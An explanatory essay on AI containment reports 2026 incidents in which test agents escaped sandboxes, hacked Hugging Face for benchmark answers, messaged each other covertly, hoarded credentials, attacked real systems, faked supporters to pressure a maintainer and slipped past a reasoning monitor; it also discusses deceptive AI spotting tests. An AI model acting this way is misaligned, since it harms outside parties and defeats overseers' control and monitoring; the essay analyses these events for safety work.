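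If a deceptive AI fails to recognise one test in five, and misbehaves in those it doesn't recognise, its chance of passing ten independent tests is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An AI that seemed as likely to be deceptive as not before testing would then have only about a 10% chance of being deceptive after passing all ten. But if the tests share a feature that reveals they are tests, a deceptive AI that has learned to spot it will pass them all. Researchers can try to make the tests more realistic, but a perfectly realistic test of what an AI does with real power would require giving it that power.

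## What has happened to real AI systems in sandboxes?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anybody wants to keep an AI in a box, though the designs for a safe oracle all assume that somebody does. On If Anyone Builds It, they begin their answer to whether developers could just keep an AI boxed with "They won't." They recall sceptics telling them fifteen years ago that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action. Companies now connect their AIs to the internet, let them run code and sell products that read a customer's email, photos and calendar, because an AI with that access makes more money. They add that a company that held back would only leave the future to a more reckless competitor.

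In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. That access is now routine, and developers get more done with it. The engineers say better training and safeguards have made a failure less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that agents inside AI companies often have permissions comparable to those of human employees. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what the agents do.

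So "They won't" fairly describes how companies deploy AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic both still run training tasks and tests in sandboxes. Sandboxes matter most in tests of hacking ability. To see the most a model can do, testers switch off the filters that would normally stop it from hacking and tell it to break into something. The sandbox then has to make up for the missing filters. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all reported serious incidents from such tests in the summer of 2026.

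### OpenAI's test

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI can exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet access and could reach only one internal service, which they needed to install approved software. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

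Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The company had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and the agents had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's security team to the agents, and two days later OpenAI said publicly that they were its own. The damage seems to have been limited. The agents reached several credentials and some internal datasets, according to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models.

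OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to May 26, 54 days before that alert. One internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't know how much it mattered. They made repairs and restarted the tests, and the agents were soon online again. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It wasn't running on these tests, but OpenAI later found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

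The agents attacked another company to get a better score. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI hadn't meant the agents to communicate, but they had found a way to leave each other messages. Booth's early account says that the stolen material helped them score higher, but OpenAI later found that it made no difference. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating in simpler ways, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had got it.

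### Tests that were already online

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on July 30. Anthropic (2026) added a fourth in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding nothing else as serious. In all four cases, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise whose instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the models did not need to hack their way out.

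In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it identified them as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

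Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated, but by September it had changed its mind. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but when researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it wasn't, the model mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to do harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

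In 10 of the 122 runs of AISI's test, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that this was not an escape from a sandbox. AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet so that agents could download the tools they needed. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the activity had been going on for about three days by then.

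According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The numbers are small, but misbehaviour seems to depend on the model as well as the sandbox. The tasks matter too. AISI set some up wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed without going outside the exercise. OpenAI's agents similarly struggled with tasks that no model had ever solved. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of AISI's runs the agent misbehaved despite having everything it needed to solve the task properly.

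### Was it just a bad box?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She used to audit high-risk systems, such as those in nuclear power plants, which engineers often air-gap, or physically cut off from the internet. OpenAI's models could connect to a service for downloading software, so in her view the environment was never truly sealed. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, also thinks OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap the test, though he says he doesn't know the details of the set-up.

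There is plenty to support this reading, in which OpenAI's failure was one of engineering. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, harshly criticizes the company's response to the early warnings. Green says the security team rebuilt the system in July without fixing a separate flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. But this seems to help Khlaaf's case, because testers can easily miss flaws in a connection, and having no connection avoids that risk.

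Air-gapping an AI test is harder than the comparison with a power plant suggests. The tasks need software, which somebody would have to load beforehand, and the sandbox needs a link to the model, which usually runs on other computers. Since the incidents, Anthropic has by default run hacking tests in a sandbox that has no internet access and connects only to the model, but it accepts that some tests may need the internet.

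Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, objected to the word "rogue". He told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes a similar point in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), calling what AISI saw "genie behavior". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, agrees that the model hadn't developed malicious goals of its own. But he thinks "rogue" is fair for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

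Hobbhahn has the better of this, I think most readers of OpenAI's account would agree, because some agents could tell where the limits were.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others saw what the group was doing and refused to join. Woodward is still right that the agents were trying to finish the exercise.

Hobbhahn worries more about future models. If people couldn't contain a model at this level, he asks, what should they expect of much more powerful ones? An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also wants stronger containment, but says people should prepare for a world in which even best practices aren't good enough.

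Khlaaf and Hobbhahn could both be right, because she is explaining why this sandbox failed and he is asking whether better ones will contain AI models. The incidents provide little evidence on his question, since OpenAI's sandbox had a flawed connection and the other tests were already online. When Anthropic checked recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found models exploiting configuration mistakes, but none that had broken through the boundary to reach something outside. That is mildly encouraging about well-built sandboxes and today's models.

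### Miles's argument after the incidents

In OpenAI's case, the weak point was the one connection that the work required, as Miles would expect. The agents in AISI's test had internet access because it was useful, which also fits his argument. Anthropic's four incidents fit less well because those exercises were supposed to run offline, so nobody had to choose between a safe test and a useful one. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises as intended would have prevented all four incidents.

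Miles was talking about a superintelligence, and none of these models is one. OpenAI's models still found a way out of their sandbox that its builders hadn't thought of, so an AI evidently doesn't have to be superintelligent to escape an ordinary sandbox. But this doesn't show whether a superintelligence could escape the best sandbox people can build.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all trace the behaviour to the tasks. Internet access was useful for completing them, and escape was not a goal in itself. This is a mild form of the instrumental convergence that Miles described in 2021. OpenAI also found a stronger form, in which some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

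The prototype's escape wasn't permanent. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, then paused some of its training while it improved security. According to Green, OpenAI had to pause training again in September after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot. People can reverse an escape by models like these and then have to guard against another, whereas Miles's third step involves a single, irreversible loss.

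However, this was easy because the models didn't try to stay out. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, months after the model's run had ended. An AI that wanted to remain at large and could copy itself to another computer could have done a great deal in that time.

The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code acted as a gatekeeper without having agreed to, and held firm against both the model and the supporters it invented. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Anthropic had mixed results when it tested software monitors on its own incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's insistence that the situation was a simulation. Miles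 had doubted in 2021 that one AI could safely watch another, and Mythos 5 got past this monitor apparently without trying to.

Miles would rather have a system that doesn't want to do bad things, and one of Anthropic's experiments gives that preference some support. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated for reward or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models didn't misbehave to the same degree, so the willingness to leave a sandbox seems to depend partly on training. But training hasn't removed it, since in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

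AISI doesn't think alignment alone is enough. AISI (2026) says test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. AISI also studies why the models misbehaved. It paused its riskiest tests after the incident and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. Anthropic calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers, and wants Claude to behave well when the others fail. Both positions are compatible with Miles's view that some limits are sensible as long as safety doesn't depend on them.

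METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and based entirely on Anthropic's internal report, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right that safety depends mainly on limited capabilities, that protection will weaken as the models improve.
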